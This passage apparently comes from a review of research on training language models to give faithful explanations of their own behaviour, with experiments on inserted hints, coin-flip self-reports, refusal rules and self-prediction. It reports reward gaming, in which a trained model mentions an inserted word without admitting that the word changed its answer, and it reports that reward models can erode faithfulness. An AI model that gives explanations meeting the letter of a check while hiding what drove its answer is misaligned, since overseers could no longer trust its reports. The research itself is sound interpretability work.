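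A model trained on posts often named words like "hate" and "love" in posts but "Iraq" and "Google" in headlines, so the models had not simply memorised a list of words. A person would probably pick similar words without knowing anything about the model, so these choices are better evidence that the explanations are plausible than that they are faithful.

### Faithfulness as a reward

Reinforcement learning has a model write several explanations and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, rather than showing it the right explanation. *Truthful or Fabricated?* reports that when the scores come from a reward model, training can make explanations less faithful, because the reward model cannot compare them with how the language model reached its decision.

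In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for explaining its answers faithfully. They inserted a single word or an opinion, such as a teacher's belief in a wrong answer, into a question. The reward was 1 if the model's explanation mentioned an insertion that changed its answer or left out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

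The test is the correlation between $I$ and $M$ over a whole dataset. If the insertion changes the answer in half of the examples, this is just the average reward on another scale. With $a$ for the share of examples where $I = M$ and $m$ for the share of explanations that mention the insertion,

$$\text{corr}(I, M) = \frac{a - \tfrac12}{\sqrt{m(1-m)}}$$

A model that mentions half of the insertions and earns the reward 83% of the time scores 0.66. The reward is therefore almost the same as the test, as in hide-least training. The table gives the correlation before and after training, for test examples from the training datasets and for two datasets with other kinds of questions.

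| Insertion | Llama-3.1-8B: same datasets | Llama-3.1-8B: new datasets | Qwen3-8B: same datasets | Qwen3-8B: new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Opinion | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

The new datasets are the harder test, and only one of the four results on them is high. Training on one kind of insertion also did little to improve results on the other. The best result came from the Llama model trained on opinions, which scored 0.18 on inserted words (the paper's text describes this transfer in the opposite direction).

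A model cannot game the reward by mentioning every insertion or none, because either gives a correlation of zero. Cheah and colleagues also found no sign that the models copied more of the question into their explanations. But the reward requires only that the inserted word appear in the explanation. In one of their examples, inserting the word "tutorially" made the Llama model reject the answer it would otherwise have chosen. After training, the model's explanation used the word in passing, while describing something the person in the question need not worry about. The explanation earned the full reward even though it did not say that the word had changed the answer.

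Cheah and colleagues computed the influence labels used for the reward once, from the original model, while the test uses the trained model's answers. They acknowledge that the scores could have risen partly because the answers drifted towards the old labels. They did not measure this drift or check whether training made the model less accurate on the questions.

### A reward checked against known facts

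Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, avoid fixed labels by sampling new behaviour and new explanations at every update. They also ran an experiment in which they knew the right explanation. They trained a model to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads, and told it the probabilities for only 50. For 40 of the others, they then asked the model to state each coin's probability and rewarded it according to how well the number predicted its own simulated flips. For $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the reward for stating $b$ is

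$$h\log b + t\log(1-b)$$

With 7 heads and 3 tails, this is highest at $b = 0.7$. The reward never uses the true probability, so the true probability can serve as an independent check. Pres and colleagues measured agreement with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect answers, 0 for answers no better than giving the average for every coin, and negative for worse ones. Measured against the true probabilities, $R^2$ for the 40 coins rose from −0.40 to 0.60. For the last 10 coins, which the loop never used, it reached 0.63, close to the 0.69 of a model that had learned the true probabilities of the other 90.

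This is good evidence that a model can learn to report something about its own behaviour that nobody told it directly. But the coins are a favourable case, because a single number fully describes the behaviour.

In a second experiment, the model wrote rules about which requests it would refuse. An outside model used these rules to predict the refusals, and its accuracy rose from 36% to 92%. The outside model is a useful check because the model that wrote the rules also judged whether responses followed them.

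Pres and colleagues also did the reverse, training the behaviour to fit the rules. The failure rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, without a substantial increase in refusals of harmless ones. This worked because the rules were sensible. The reward measures only whether rule and behaviour agree, so training on a bad rule could entrench the bad behaviour it describes.

### Outdated explanations

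Labels computed before training describe the original model, which training then changes. Saliency guided training avoids this problem by recomputing its explanations for every batch. For a language model, recomputing the labels requires new answers to both the original and the edited prompts. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that recomputing them may often be unnecessary.

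They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", and recorded its answers with and without the hint. They then trained it to say whether its answer would change if the hint were removed, and to what. The labels always came from the original model. A second term in the loss kept the model's answers close to the original ones:

$$L = \text{CE}(\text{explanations}) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{original}}\,\|\,p_{\text{current}}\big)$$

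Even with this term, the trained model answered about 20% of test questions differently from the original model, with the hint, without it, or both. Its explanations matched its current behaviour 88% of the time and the original model's behaviour 78.5% of the time, although it had been trained only on the original's behaviour. When the two behaviours called for different explanations, its explanations matched its current behaviour 79% of the time. This figure was 82% for judging people's conduct in stories from Reddit and 63% for predicting whether a user's stated role would change a refusal.

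One possible reason is that the drifted behaviour was easier to describe. To check, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the drifted model's answers and explanations. The copy described the drifted model correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with 88% when the drifted model described itself.

A simpler explanation is that the trained model answers the question again as if the hint were absent and reports the result, which would be its current answer rather than the old one. An experiment by Guo and colleagues supports this. They copied the network's internal activations from one prompt into another and measured how far each copy shifted the answer and the explanation. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.89 in the trained model and 0.20 in the original. The trained model's explanation therefore seems to use much of the same computation as its answer.

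The effect depends on the second term in the loss. Without that term, the model's behaviour drifted much further, and its explanations matched the original model better than the current one. A weight of only 0.005 was enough to restore the effect.

The labels did not have to come from the same model. Guo and colleagues replaced Qwen's labels with those of Llama-3.1-8B, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of questions. The trained model still described its own behaviour better than it described Llama's, though its accuracy on its own behaviour fell from 88% to 69%. The effect required more agreement in another of their experiments, where it appeared only if at least 70% of the labels matched the model's current behaviour. That experiment used random errors and a learning rate five times as high, so 70% is not a general threshold.

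Guo and colleagues also deliberately changed the model's behaviour by teaching it answers to nonsense science questions, without any explanations of those answers. Its descriptions of how a hint affected its answers were then 90.5% accurate, and 79.8% accurate on nonsense questions it had never seen. So for this kind of question, training on old labels taught the model a procedure that kept working as its behaviour changed. Recomputing the labels matters less when a model can learn such a procedure and its behaviour stays fairly close to the labels during training.

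The conditions for this effect are still poorly understood. Higher learning rates caused more drift but strengthened the effect, contrary to what Guo and colleagues expected. The effect also disappeared when they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, with a rank (a measure of those weights' capacity) of 80 or less. Each model learned about only one kind of cue.

Guo and colleagues tested two models trained on explanations alongside other text and found that they kept most of their general ability. Most scores improved or changed by about two points or less. But in one model, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 87.3% to 82.6%, and the score on a truthfulness test fell from 54.5% to 47.8%. The other text could have caused these losses, since the study had no version trained on that text without the explanations.

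### Whether the model has special access to itself

A model might learn to describe its behaviour using internal information that no outsider has. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, calls this the privileged access hypothesis. Alternatively, the model may learn from the training examples how a model like it tends to behave, which any other capable model could also learn. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers train a second model on the same examples and test whether it predicts the first model's behaviour equally well.

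*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a wide range of behaviours. An investigating agent looked for odd responses to real users' prompts, edited the prompts and measured how often each response recurred. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. When the parameters were renamed "a" and "b", it made this mistake in 1 of 30. The training question is a yes-or-no question about whether a given edit would change the behaviour.

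Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 questions about Qwen's behaviour, then trained fresh copies of both on the same number about Llama's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. All four trained models matched or nearly matched Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that only read the prompt and the response.

The training improved predictions on new behaviours and on planted hints, which were not in the training data. So a model can become much better at predicting its own behaviour without any sign of special access to its own workings.

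Outdated labels do not seem to have made the models' predictions worse. Karvonen and colleagues trained another version of Qwen with a penalty that kept its ordinary behaviour almost fixed, so the labels stayed accurate, but its predictions were no better. The penalty also preserved Qwen's ability to reason step by step before answering, which training without it had damaged.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), by contrast, found an advantage for self-explanation in all three kinds of explanation it tested. One was the effect of hints, for which it used the same pair of models as Karvonen and colleagues. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, even without training on explanations, models' explanations of their own answers helped others predict their behaviour more than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer.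 The review also cites a negative result, in which models predicted their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of their output, no better than that of other models.

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs, but suggest that the advantage may be fragile or may need more data to appear across a broad range of behaviours. The difference in questions could also matter. Guo and colleagues ask the model which answer it would choose without the hint. The model can find this by answering the question itself, while another model may well choose a different answer. Karvonen and colleagues ask only whether an edit matters, which a careful reader can often guess from the text. They also trained with LoRA at rank 64, within the range where Guo and colleagues saw no coupling, so the test is worth repeating with full training.

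Predicting the effect of a given edit is also easier than finding the cause of a behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write full explanations, which helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.
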